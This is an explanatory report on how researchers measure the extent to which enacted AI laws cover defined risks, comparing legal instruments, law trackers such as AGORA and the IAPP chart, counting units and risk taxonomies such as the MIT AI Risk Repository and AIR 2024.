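# Measuring How Well Enacted AI Laws Cover the Risks They Claim to Address

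## What it means for a law to cover a risk

Governments have written many laws about artificial intelligence in the past few years, usually citing its risks. An AI system may treat job applicants unfairly, leak personal data, help a fraudster, or behave in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Researchers have begun to compare a set of legal texts (a corpus) with an ordered list of defined AI risks (a risk taxonomy) to find which risks the texts cover, which they cover twice, and which they leave out. For instance, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) assessed 684 US federal documents for their coverage of 24 risks.

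Saying that a statute "covers" voice fraud can mean that the phrase appears anywhere in it, or that fewer people lose money to cloned voices once it is in force. A statute can meet the first definition but not the second for many reasons, starting with the kind of text that contains the phrase.

### Which texts bind whom

An instrument is any single governing text, and a provision is one section or clause of it. Instruments differ in whom they can bind.

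| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that a legislature has passed | Whoever its wording names: firms, private persons, public bodies |
| Regulation (US sense) | An agency's rule, under a power that a statute gives the agency | Whoever the rule names, within the limits of that power |
| Executive order | A president's written directive | Mostly government agencies and officials |
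| Guidance | An agency's account of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion | In general, nobody |
| Bill | A proposal for a statute | Nobody, until it becomes law |
| Company policy | A firm's rules for its own staff and products | The firm's staff, through their employment |

"Binding law" means the statutes and regulations that are in force and create legal obligations. Executive orders are harder to classify. An order can impose duties on every federal agency, but Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that it has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it.

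A document's label does not always determine its legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), guidance lacks the force of law and skips the public comment period that a regulation normally needs. Yet a federal appeals court agreed to review one piece of environmental guidance, despite its standard disclaimer, because it required state authorities to change the terms of permits. A statute can also give legal effect to a voluntary text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. But under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company that finds its own violation through internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI.

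European legal terms can mislead American readers. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, a regulation is a law of the Union itself, binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, is a regulation. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, so it normally applies to firms through the national laws that implement it. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

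### A table of laws and risks

The field's basic tool is a table with laws as rows and risks as columns. Suppose a country has three instruments on AI. Its Hiring Software Act requires employers to test hiring software for bias before using it, and the preamble mentions job losses and leaks of applicants' data. An executive order requires government agencies to test any AI system for bias before use and to encrypt the personal data it holds. The Synthetic Voice Act requires sellers of voice-cloning software to check that the speaker has consented, and its opening findings mention stolen recordings and other leaked data.

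| | Unfair discrimination | Fraud with cloned voices | Leaks of personal data | Loss of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring Software Act | duty | – | named | named |
| Order on Government AI | duty | – | duty | – |
| Synthetic Voice Act | – | duty | named | – |

"Duty" marks an operative duty, meaning a provision that requires, forbids or permits something. "Named" marks a text that only mentions the risk.

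Ranking risks by how many instruments mention them wrongly places leaks of personal data above cloned voices. Leaks rank first because all three instruments name them, but the only duty falls on government agencies, so private firms have no new obligations. Only one instrument mentions cloned voices, but it binds the people who sell the software.

A gap is a risk that no provision covers under the stated test, so any claim that a gap exists has to state the test used. If a provision only has to mention a risk to cover it, this country has no gaps. If the provision has to impose an operative duty, loss of jobs is a gap. If that duty has to fall on private firms, leaks of personal data are also a gap.

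Two or more provisions in the same column overlap only if they address the same risk, the same duty-holder (the person or body that a provision binds) and the same stage of an AI system's life. The two duties on discrimination mostly bind different parties, because one applies to employers and the other to agencies. They overlap only when an agency uses hiring software to recruit its own staff, in which case it has to satisfy both.

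An empty cell shows only that these three instruments do not address the risk. The country may have an old data-protection statute that binds every firm, whether or not it uses AI. Tables of this kind usually leave out such general law, which applies to AI but was not written for it. Hung and colleagues found little AI-specific text about finance and health care, but they caution that general law already regulates both sectors heavily.

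Real tables vary in design. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has countries as rows and areas of governance as columns, and each cell records the instrument with the most legal force. Japan and Kenya have an entry in every column, though neither has any hard law in the field.

### Six questions behind one word

Coverage is the degree to which an instrument or a corpus addresses a risk. People who report coverage may be answering any of six questions, listed here from weakest to strongest.

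1. Is the risk named? The text mentions it somewhere, perhaps only in the preamble.
2. Is there an operative duty about it?
3. Does the duty reach the party and the system that create the risk?
4. Can it be enforced? A duty is enforceable if it is in force, definite enough for someone to breach, and backed by a person or body with the power to act on a breach.
5. Is it enforced? Somebody investigates, sues or fines.
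6. Does harm fall?

Each step requires different evidence. A scorer can tell whether a law names a risk and sets a duty by reading the text carefully. To judge the law's reach, the scorer also has to know who builds, sells and uses the systems in question. Evidence of enforcement is found in case files and agency budgets, and a fall in harm shows up, if anywhere, in data on injuries, losses or complaints.

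A law can meet later items on the list without meeting earlier ones. An anti-discrimination statute from before the computer age may bind every employer and have an active enforcer without ever mentioning software. A scorer who begins by searching for named AI risks will exclude it.

A law can name a risk and impose a duty to avoid it, but bind only some of the people who could cause the harm. Section 552.053 of the AI statute Texas passed in 2025, in force since January 1, 2026, is headed "Social scoring". It provides that "A governmental entity may not use or deploy an artificial intelligence system" that classifies people by their behaviour or personal characteristics with the intent to assign a score that may lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, among other harms. The section names the risk, and "may not" creates an operative duty. But it does not apply to a landlord, lender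 or online marketplace that scores people in this way, because none of them is a governmental entity. The statute's definition of that term also excludes public universities and hospital districts. The preceding section, on manipulation, begins "A person may not develop or deploy", so the legislature appears to have chosen the narrower wording for social scoring deliberately.

How serious this failure is depends on how the scorer defines social scoring. The clause covers most of the source of the risk if the risk is a state grading its citizens, but it misses private actors if the risk is anyone grading anyone else. A study therefore cannot justify its score for the clause without stating which definition it used.

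The Texas statute gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the chapter, apart from some follow-on sanctions by licensing agencies, and bars private lawsuits. The attorney general must give notice and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the violator cures the breach in that time. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court finds curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it finds incurable. The law therefore has an enforcer with a sanction, but its text cannot show how often the attorney general uses that sanction. To find out, an auditor would have to ask for the complaints submitted through the website the statute requires and for records of the investigations that followed.

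Most published measurements use the weaker meanings of coverage on the list. Hung and colleagues distinguish a brief mention of a risk from a detailed account of governance measures, which partly addresses the question about duties. Their corpus also contains proposals that never became law, and they call what they measure "documentary attention". They raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk but never turn it into enforceable terms, and add that a document's length and detail cannot prove that this has happened.

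Adequacy goes beyond all six questions. It means that the law as a whole, including general law and its enforcement, reduces a risk to the level its makers aimed at. A change in harm is not enough to judge this, because harm can fall when a product goes out of fashion and can rise under a good law when ten times as many people use the product. AI law also has no agreed number for the target level, whereas bank regulators state the capital they expect of a bank as a ratio that an accountant can check. Anyone who calls an AI law adequate therefore has to establish first what its makers were aiming at.

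Counting laws does not measure any of this. Counts are easy to find because several organisations maintain trackers, which are running lists of AI laws and policies. But if the invented country split its Synthetic Voice Act into two statutes, its total would rise by a third and no one's duties would change. A count also gives a ban the same weight as one of the documents in the study by Hung and colleagues, a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research priority.

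### What a law claims to address

To hold a law to its makers' promises, one has to find the promises. They tend to sit in particular places.

European drafting rules separate a law's stated reasons from its duties. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* for drafters divides an act into title, preamble and enacting terms, with annexes where necessary. The numbered recitals in the preamble give the reasons for the act and may not contain binding rules, while the enacting terms may not contain wishes or political declarations. A law that mentions a risk only in a recital therefore imposes no duty to address it. The enacting terms can include a purpose clause, as they do in the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as for democracy, the rule of law and the environment.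 Checking whether the Act covers the risks to these interests means searching the remaining articles for duties about environmental harm as well as discrimination.

American statutes often open with findings, which describe the problem, and purposes, which state what Congress hopes to achieve. *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* (Shobe, 2019) found them in a majority of significant bills over almost thirty years. Findings and purposes are law like the rest of the statute, though courts seldom cite them. Political staff write them, whereas professional drafters often write the technical provisions, which may be one reason a law's duties don't match its stated purposes. The office that compiles the US Code usually moves findings and purposes into notes, and sometimes omits them, so an auditor should work from the act as Congress passed it.

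The official title of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the statute that contains the social-scoring clause, mentions only regulating the use of AI systems and providing civil penalties. The purpose clause, in chapter 551 of the code, contains a much broader promise to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI. Wrong medical advice from a chatbot is surely a foreseeable risk. Chapter 552, which contains the prohibitions, requires health-care providers to disclose their use of AI but sets no standard of accuracy.

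Measuring a law against such claims tests whether legislators did what they set out to do. This is fair to narrow laws, which are not marked down for risks they were never meant to address. But it also favors legislatures that promise little, since they can keep every promise and still leave most dangers unaddressed. A promise as broad as the Texas one is of little use as a standard until someone breaks it down into separate risks.

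An outside list of risks, by contrast, can expose a risk that no legislature has thought about, as when Hung and colleagues found no federal document that mentioned the welfare and rights of AI systems. It is better for assessing a whole corpus of laws than a single statute, because even a good law on hiring software will leave most of a 24-item list uncovered. The list also reflects the judgement of whoever drew it up, and someone who thinks AI welfare is not a risk will not see its omission as a gap.

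### Who uses the measurements

Legislators can use a table of laws and risks to see which risks to legislate on next and where a new bill would duplicate an old one. A law's own claims are more useful to public auditors, who can check an agency's conduct against them. Researchers compare countries, or the same country over time.

Firms must comply with many instruments at once, so they use crosswalks, tables that match the items of one instrument to those of another so that a single piece of work can satisfy both. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) examines such matches among the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It argues that a match can fail unnoticed when the instruments differ in legal status, in whom they govern or in what they mean by risk. Many of the AI Act's duties apply to a particular system rather than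 to a company's management, so a firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may still have a product on the market that breaches the Act.

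## Choosing which laws to count: the trackers compared

Before scoring how well AI laws cover risks, researchers need a list of laws. They usually take it from a tracker, whose makers have already decided what counts as an AI law. These decisions differ so much that counts of the AI laws US states passed in 2025 range from about 20 to 159.

### Six trackers and their keepers

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, supplied the documents that Hung and colleagues scored. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology runs the archive through its Emerging Technology Observatory. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025). The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, charts state bills in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). The National Conference of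 State Legislatures (NCSL) also tracks state bills, on behalf of the legislatures. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports NCSL's running total for March.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), covers legislation in its policy chapter. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *AI policy how are governments responding*, gives the main totals, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) sets out the counting rules. The last of the six is a report on state bills published on November 30 by CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms.

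| Tracker | Size and places | What gets in | Unit | Text and legal status | Keeper and interest | What an auditor cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | About 1,000 documents, mostly US federal | Texts that directly and substantively address AI | A law, or one AI-related part of a larger law | Full text where feasible; proposed, enacted or defunct | Georgetown and Purdue researchers | What general law requires; what most states have done |
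| OECD Navigator | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Public AI policies, from strategies to laws | A policy or initiative | An entry that shows who added and updated it, and when | OECD analysts, and governments describing their own work | What a government chose not to report |
| IAPP chart | 8 signed laws; 55 rows of active bills in 22 states (March 2026) | Bills that bind private firms across industries | A bill, or a pair of companion bills | Links to texts; six stages from introduction to signature | An association whose members help firms comply | Duties on governments or on a single industry |
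| NCSL | Over 800 bills in 44 states and D.C. (March 2026) | Bills related to AI | A bill | Status of each bill | The legislatures' own association | From the total, how many bills would bind anyone |
| Stanford AI Index | G20 countries; 25 US federal laws, 2016–2025 | Enacted laws, found by keyword and then checked | A law, counted once | Enacted laws only; the headline figure is a total | A university institute | How much each law matters |
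| CCIA report | US states, by theme | Proposals on topics such as chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas | A bill, as an example | Bill numbers, with the association's comments | Technology firms that the bills would regulate | What share of all state law the examples represent |

CCIA lobbies on the bills it describes. Its *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025), the previous edition, praises task forces that study AI and says the group joined a coalition letter against California's AB 1064, which CCIA read as a ban on any chatbot that children could reach. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, announces the new edition and calls for a consistent national approach. A list of this kind helps identify the bills that firms are fighting, but it is a poor sample of state law. The OECD's contributors have a milder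 bias, because governments describing their own policies have an obvious reason to appear active.

The trackers also borrow from one another. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) lists the OECD's database and a global tracker by the IAPP among the sources AGORA's staff search for candidates. So finding the same law in all three is weak evidence that any of them is complete.

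### How a text gets into AGORA

Arnold and colleagues complain that earlier trackers tended not to publish their criteria for including a document. AGORA's criteria are public, so an outsider can see where they produce odd results.

A text qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners reject a text as insubstantial if it mentions AI only in passing, in congressional findings, or in the explanatory material accompanying a new regulation. The text need not use the words "artificial intelligence", so laws on self-driving cars and synthetic media can qualify. The "directly" requirement excludes most laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they apply to it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* gives the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is out of scope, although a regulation or guidance document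 that applies the Act to racially discriminatory AI is in scope.

AGORA can therefore include nonbinding guidance but omit the statute it is based on. Arnold and colleagues defend the rule on practical grounds, since the general law that might bear on AI is potentially unbounded and people could argue over every item in it. That is a fair reason for an archive, but auditors can use AGORA to identify gaps only in AI-specific text.

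One screener decides whether a text is in scope, asking colleagues about hard cases. The screener then finds the official version, records its title and dates, and, where feasible, saves the text and divides it into segments, often following its own sections. An annotator reads the whole document and decides which of 77 tags apply. A second annotator rereads it and settles any disagreement with the first. A language model drafts the summaries, which carry a warning until a person has reviewed them.

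The tags fall into five groups:

- risk factors, which are traits of a system such as bias or poor security;
- harms that may follow, such as injury or financial loss;
- governance strategies, such as evaluation or disclosure;
- incentives for compliance, such as fines and subsidies;
- application domains, such as transport or defense.

Annotators consider only the operative text, so a tag is better evidence than a keyword search, but it does not establish that anyone has an obligation. The codebook's definition of "evaluation", for example, includes both requiring and encouraging people to evaluate AI systems. Someone looking for mandatory tests has to open each document with that tag and check whether it requires evaluation or only encourages it.

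To test how consistently people apply the tags, the team gave the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. The pairs scored 0.83 overall on Gwet's AC1, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree. Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1, so an auditor should check a tag's reliability before basing a result on it. The test did not cover the earlier decision about which documents to include in the archive, which matters more for a count. The team hoped to have two people screen each text if it had the capacity.

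AGORA focuses heavily on US federal law. In July 2024, US federal laws and regulations, or sections of them, made up 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents. The team aims to collect every federal law and regulation on AI enacted or proposed since 2020, along with all executive orders, but it gathers state and foreign texts as it comes across them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* website describes its state and local collection as "not comprehensive". A low count of Californian or Chinese duties in AGORA therefore reflects the team's priorities, and a researcher would need other sources to study the law of California or China.

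### Dead bills in the corpus

AGORA includes proposals as well as enacted laws. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to classify AGORA's documents and labelled the great majority "hard law". Of those, 43% were enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were proposals. The label describes the kind of text, so it includes bills that would have been binding if they had passed.

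Suppose that 40 of every 100 such documents mention fraud. Only 43 of the 100 are enacted, so the share of enacted texts that mention fraud could be anywhere from 0%, if all 40 mentions are in the other 57, to 93%, if all 40 are in enacted texts. The 40% figure therefore can't be reported as the share of hard law on AI that addresses fraud. An auditor can find that share only by filtering on legal status first. Bills are useful only as evidence of what legislators are worrying about.

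### 147 documents from 24 statutes

The choice of unit can distort a count even when every text in it is law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers all 147 AGORA documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 are parts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the large law that Congress passes each year to authorize military spending. Those 111 documents come from just five acts, for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, and the other 36 come from 19 other laws, so the whole set comes from 24 statutes.

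AGORA's staff have good reason to split these defense acts. The act for fiscal 2025 has more than 300,000 words, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *All AI provisions 2025 NDAA*, and a tag on the whole act would be almost meaningless. An auditor also can't exclude the defense acts as off-topic, because the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which contains a statutory definition of AI, is Division E of the defense act for fiscal 2021, according to Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

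But splitting changes breadth, the share of instruments that mention a given risk. If all 111 defense documents mentioned cybersecurity and no other document did, breadth would be 76% by document and 21% by statute. Both figures are correct, so readers learn very little from a breadth figure unless the study states which unit it counted.

The Stanford count, by contrast, includes each law once, however many AI provisions it contains, and totals 25 US federal laws from 2016 through 2025. This total is close to 24 partly by luck, because the periods and search rules differ, but the closeness suggests that splitting laws accounts for most of the difference between 25 and 147.

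The contents of the 147 documents are another reason to be careful with the phrase "AI laws", which the observatory's follow-up article uses for them. That article, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, finds that most of the documents commission studies, assess impacts, give support, bring people together or call for further governance documents. Very few set performance requirements. One section tells a Defense Department official to design a pilot program for aerial refueling logistics. Another allows grants for teaching AI, among a dozen or so subjects, to cadets in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps. These are operative provisions, and some create real duties for officials, but they place no requirements on a company that sells a chatbot to the public.

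### Sorting unlike instruments

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a way to sort such texts before anyone counts them. Its starting complaint is that people say "AI regulation" both of the British government's "pro-innovation approach", which contains no binding requirements, and of the EU's AI Act, which comes with fines. The researchers separate hard law, which binds, from soft law, which does not, and describe hard-law instruments by eleven metrics:

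- adoption status, and whether the text is new or adapts existing law;
- how developed the surrounding digital law is, for instance on data protection;
- reach, meaning whether the text applies to industry, government or individuals;
- enforcement, sanctions, and the standards, audits and technical staff that put the text into operation;
- international cooperation, and consultation with firms and civil society;
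- approach, which is *ex ante* if the rules apply before harm occurs and *ex post* if they provide remedies afterwards;
- focus, which may be a technology such as generative AI or an application such as social scoring.

They applied these to five early and influential frameworks. Three of the metrics, or features close to them, already separate the five fairly well.

| Instrument | Status when the paper appeared | Focus | Breadth of the country's approach |
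|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted | Applications, with added rules for general-purpose AI | Mostly across sectors |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Technology, especially very large models | Mostly sector by sector |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Stalled | Applications and technology | Mostly across sectors |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Adopted | Technology | Between the two |
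| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Through the Senate, pending in the lower house | Applications and technology | Mostly across sectors |

The researchers had set out to study binding instruments, but only two of the five, the European and Chinese texts, were law at that point. They had deliberately included frameworks nearing implementation, and they disclose the changes in notes. Still, the case shows why adoption status must be used as a filter, not just recorded in one of eleven descriptive columns.

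The taxonomy is mainly useful to an audit for selecting the laws relevant to its question. The refueling section, for example, is classified as adopted, applying only to government, and carrying no sanction, so a table of private firms' duties would exclude it. The metrics do not include risks, so an auditor can use them to sort the laws in a coverage table but not to determine which risks each law covers. Some metrics also require evidence from outside the law. To judge enforcement budgets or consultation, the researchers had to interview experts and compare sources, and people involved in drafting a law sometimes disagreed with independent observers.

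### Why one tracker found 800 bills and another 55

In March 2026, two trackers' counts of AI bills before US state legislatures differed by a factor of about 15. The NCSL tracker listed over 800 bills from 44 states and D.C. on March 20. The IAPP's chart of March 3 had 55 rows of active bills from 22 states. Their rules for which bills to count explain the difference, roughly as follows.

| Step | Bills left |
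|---|---|
| NCSL total on March 20 | 800 |
| Move the date back to March 3 | about 600 |
| Keep only bills aimed at the private sector | about 350 |
| Drop bills on a single industry or use, leaving the IAPP's list | 64 |

The date matters because legislators introduce many bills early in the year. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) mentions an estimate of at least 240 by February 1. If bills arrived at a steady rate from then on, there were about 600 by March 3. The same article reports that the NCSL tracked 589 private-sector bills in 2025, when the states introduced over 1,000 AI bills. If the proportion was the same in 2026, about 350 of the 600 were private-sector bills. The 600 and 350 figures are estimates that assume 2026 looked like 2025.

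The last figure is an actual count. Nine of the chart's 55 rows each list two companion bills (matching texts in a legislature's two chambers), so the chart contains 64 bills. Most of the remaining drop is probably because the IAPP excludes sectoral laws, such as those that apply only to employment. It also excludes bills that would create a task force. The true effect of these exclusions may be larger, because many of the 64 bills were carried over from 2025, whereas the NCSL figure is for bills introduced in the 2026 session.

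Both trackers count whole bills, so the splitting of omnibus acts does not affect this comparison. The definition of AI probably matters less than the rules on subject and duty-holder, since the IAPP includes automated decision-making systems as well as generative AI. The definition has a clearer effect in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which reports that Brennen's center at New York University found 109 enacted state AI laws and 28 data-center laws by July 1. A tracker that treated data centers as part of AI would have reported 137 AI laws.

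None of the 55 rows was law in March, and the chart's eight signed laws all passed in 2024 or 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, put the session's total at more than 1,500 bills by the time most legislatures were finishing. Brennen's 109 laws are about 7% of that total.

Broad counts of enacted AI laws agree more closely than counts of bills. For 2025, Brennen counts 159 state AI laws, Stanford counts 150, and *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, counts 144 out of 1,208 bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counts only 20 measures likely to affect private companies directly, nine of which were still awaiting a governor's decision. The Forum excludes updates to criminal statutes, among other things, which may remove many of the 67 deepfake laws that MultiState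 counts in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

The choice of total also has political consequences. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, citing "1,200" state bills as a sign that states were taking fifty different approaches. The institute replies that 136 of 1,136 bills became law in 2025 and that 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Those 26 laws are a better starting point than the bill total for someone who wants to know what firms must now do.

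### What an auditor has to record

The first choice is the cut-off date, because every other choice depends on it. Brennen's center counted 121 state AI laws by July 1, 2025, and 159 by the end of the year, so a corpus closed in July would have missed almost a quarter of the 159. An auditor should report both the date the search ended and the period in which the laws passed.

Most trackers need finer categories for legal status. AGORA's label "Enacted" includes laws that have not yet taken effect. The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), as updated on October 6, 2025, listed seven signed laws, five of which were not due to take effect until 2026. A usable record distinguishes a bill, a bill awaiting signature, a signed law, and a law in force, and gives the date of each change.

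Jurisdiction can mean the body that made a law or the place where it applies. A corpus of Texas statutes omits the federal law that also binds people in Texas, and a corpus of French statutes omits the EU's AI Act. The auditor also has to decide whether to count the laws of cities and territories. Brennen reports that dozens of cities have paused data-center development, and a list of state laws will not include those pauses. The NCSL's 589 private-sector bills include some from Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

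An auditor should record which version of each law was scored, because a law can change while keeping its name. The IAPP's March chart lists New York's law on advanced AI models as signed, with a note that the legislature would amend it under an agreement with the governor. The chart also lists eight kinds of duty under Colorado's 2024 AI act. Brennen reports that Colorado's legislators had cut the act back substantially by July, so an auditor who scored the March text would have counted protections the state was about to remove. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) has numbered releases, which help others repeat the work, and reached version 1.30.0 on June 16. But its copies of laws are unofficial and may be out of date, so the auditor should also save the official text and the download date.

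An auditor should keep repealed texts in the record but exclude them from the score for current law. Executive Order 14110, for example, belongs in a study of US policy in 2024 but not in one of 2026. AGORA makes this difficult because it uses a single label, "Defunct", for all texts that are no longer live. Its records give the dates of proposal and latest change but have no separate field for the date of enactment. From those fields alone, an order that bound federal agencies for over a year can look the same as a bill that never left committee. The auditor has to look up whether each defunct text was ever in force and, if it was, add the dates when it took effect and stopped being binding.

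## Choosing the list of risks

A coverage table has a row for each law in the corpus and a column for each risk in a taxonomy. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), there are now dozens of these taxonomies, built on different principles for different users. Hung and colleagues used a list of 24 risks, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) used 29, and one list from 2024 has 314. The same law can score very differently depending on which list is used.

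### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team compiled the database. They looked for English-language documents that classify AI risks in general, and excluded those about a single industry or a single kind of risk. They found 17,288 records and screened 7,945, using software to judge when further reading was unlikely to turn up anything relevant. Forty-three documents qualified, and later recommendations added 31. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where possible.

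To sort the risks, the team started with an existing taxonomy for language models and changed its categories whenever risks did not fit. The risks that most often did not fit involved safety failures in AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition among developers or other failures of governance. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
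| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
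| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The best argument for a combined list is that each source leaves out many risks. On average, the documents cover eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. But a risk's inclusion shows only that someone has described it in a publication. The database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so environmental harm counts as much as weapons of mass destruction unless the auditor adds weights, for instance from a survey of experts.

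The repository also has a causal taxonomy, which labels each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent (whether it is an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it arises before or after deployment). Each label has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. 38% of the risks are attributed to human decisions and 42% to AI systems. 13% arise before deployment and 62% after it.

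The causal labels can distinguish laws that look identical in a coverage table. One law might forbid tricking a chatbot into revealing someone's medical records, while another might require developers to remove such records from training data. Both would count as covering privacy, but the first addresses a deliberate human act after release and the second addresses a mistake made before release.

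### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* bases its list of risks on rules rather than research, using eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers of large AI models. The researchers read every line themselves, without using language models, and recorded each risk that the documents named.

OpenAI's usage policy, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession and also mentioned accounting and government services. The team recorded the three kinds of advice as shared risks and created separate categories for Google's two additions. All five fall under "advice in heavily regulated industries", a category within "operational misuses", which is part of "system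 and operational risks". The hierarchy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

The company policies in AIR 2024's sample set out what users may not do with a model. The sample excludes the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. AIR 2024 is therefore very detailed about misuse, listing 11 kinds of harassment, but it is probably a poor choice for risks that involve no misbehaving user, such as a model that pursues goals of its own.

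### Broad and narrow categories

Suppose a Consumer AI Act imposes operative duties on six of the MIT subdomains: unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, loss of privacy, attacks on AI systems, fraud, and lack of transparency. These six fall in four domains. An auditor could give the Act any of the following scores.

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
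| Domains with at least one subdomain covered | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Average share covered within each domain | (2/3 + 1 + 0 + 1/3 + 0 + 0 + 1/6) ÷ 7 | 31% |
| Subdomains covered | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Domains with every subdomain covered | 1 of 7 | 14% |

Domain 7 counts as fully covered in the domain score of 57% because of one duty on transparency, although the Act does not address the other five subdomains. Legislators can also raise this score by spreading their efforts thinly. A new duty on environmental harm would raise it to 71%, whereas a new duty on toxic content would leave it at 57%. Either duty would raise the subdomain score to 29%.

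Subdomains can hide omissions too. Malware and biological weapons share a single subdomain, so a duty that concerns only malware would fill the cell.

Narrower categories do not always produce lower scores. AIR 2024 combines 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, with several kinds of discriminatory activity to produce 60 categories of discrimination. It has another 72 for privacy, so these two subjects make up 42% of the 314 categories on its lowest level. A law that banned every form of discrimination and did nothing else would cover one of the 16 categories on the second level (6%), but 60 of the 314 on the lowest level (19%). The second score is higher because the list divides discrimination into so many categories, even though the law prevents the same amount of harm.

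Detailed lists also favour texts that name specific risks. When the AIR team compared company policies, it gave a policy half a point for mentioning a category only in general terms and a full point for naming particular kinds. Under that rule, a ban on all harassment could score lower than a ban on bullying and doxxing alone, even though the general ban forbids more. The team found EU and US rules less specific than company policies, so part of any gap in measured coverage between them may reflect drafting style.

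Still, the team has a good case for using detailed categories. Every company policy it examined addresses harassment, but no company names more than six of the 11 kinds. A single broad category would have shown complete agreement. A reasonable compromise is to score the narrowest categories that annotators can apply consistently, count a general ban as covering everything it forbids, and report the totals at each level.

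### Causes, harms and uses

The MIT domains are supposed to sort risks by hazard or harm, but some subdomains are causes. Competitive dynamics, for instance, might lead developers to release unsafe systems, and lack of transparency makes other harms harder to discover and correct. If a law requires lenders to explain automated decisions, the scorer has to decide whether it covers only transparency or also the discrimination that an explanation might expose, even though crediting both counts one duty twice.

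AIR 2024 mostly lists uses, which are easier to match with legal prohibitions because both describe conduct. But the same use can cause several harms. For example, software that screens job applicants can discriminate against them and leak their data. For an audit, it seems best to use harms as the columns and record the cause and use separately. AGORA already has separate tags for risk factors, harms and application domains.

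### Lists drawn from the laws under review

Every AIR 2024 category comes from at least one of its 24 source documents, so an auditor who scored those documents as a single corpus would find all 314 categories covered. An auditor can use the list to find differences among the sources, but not to find risks that all of them missed.

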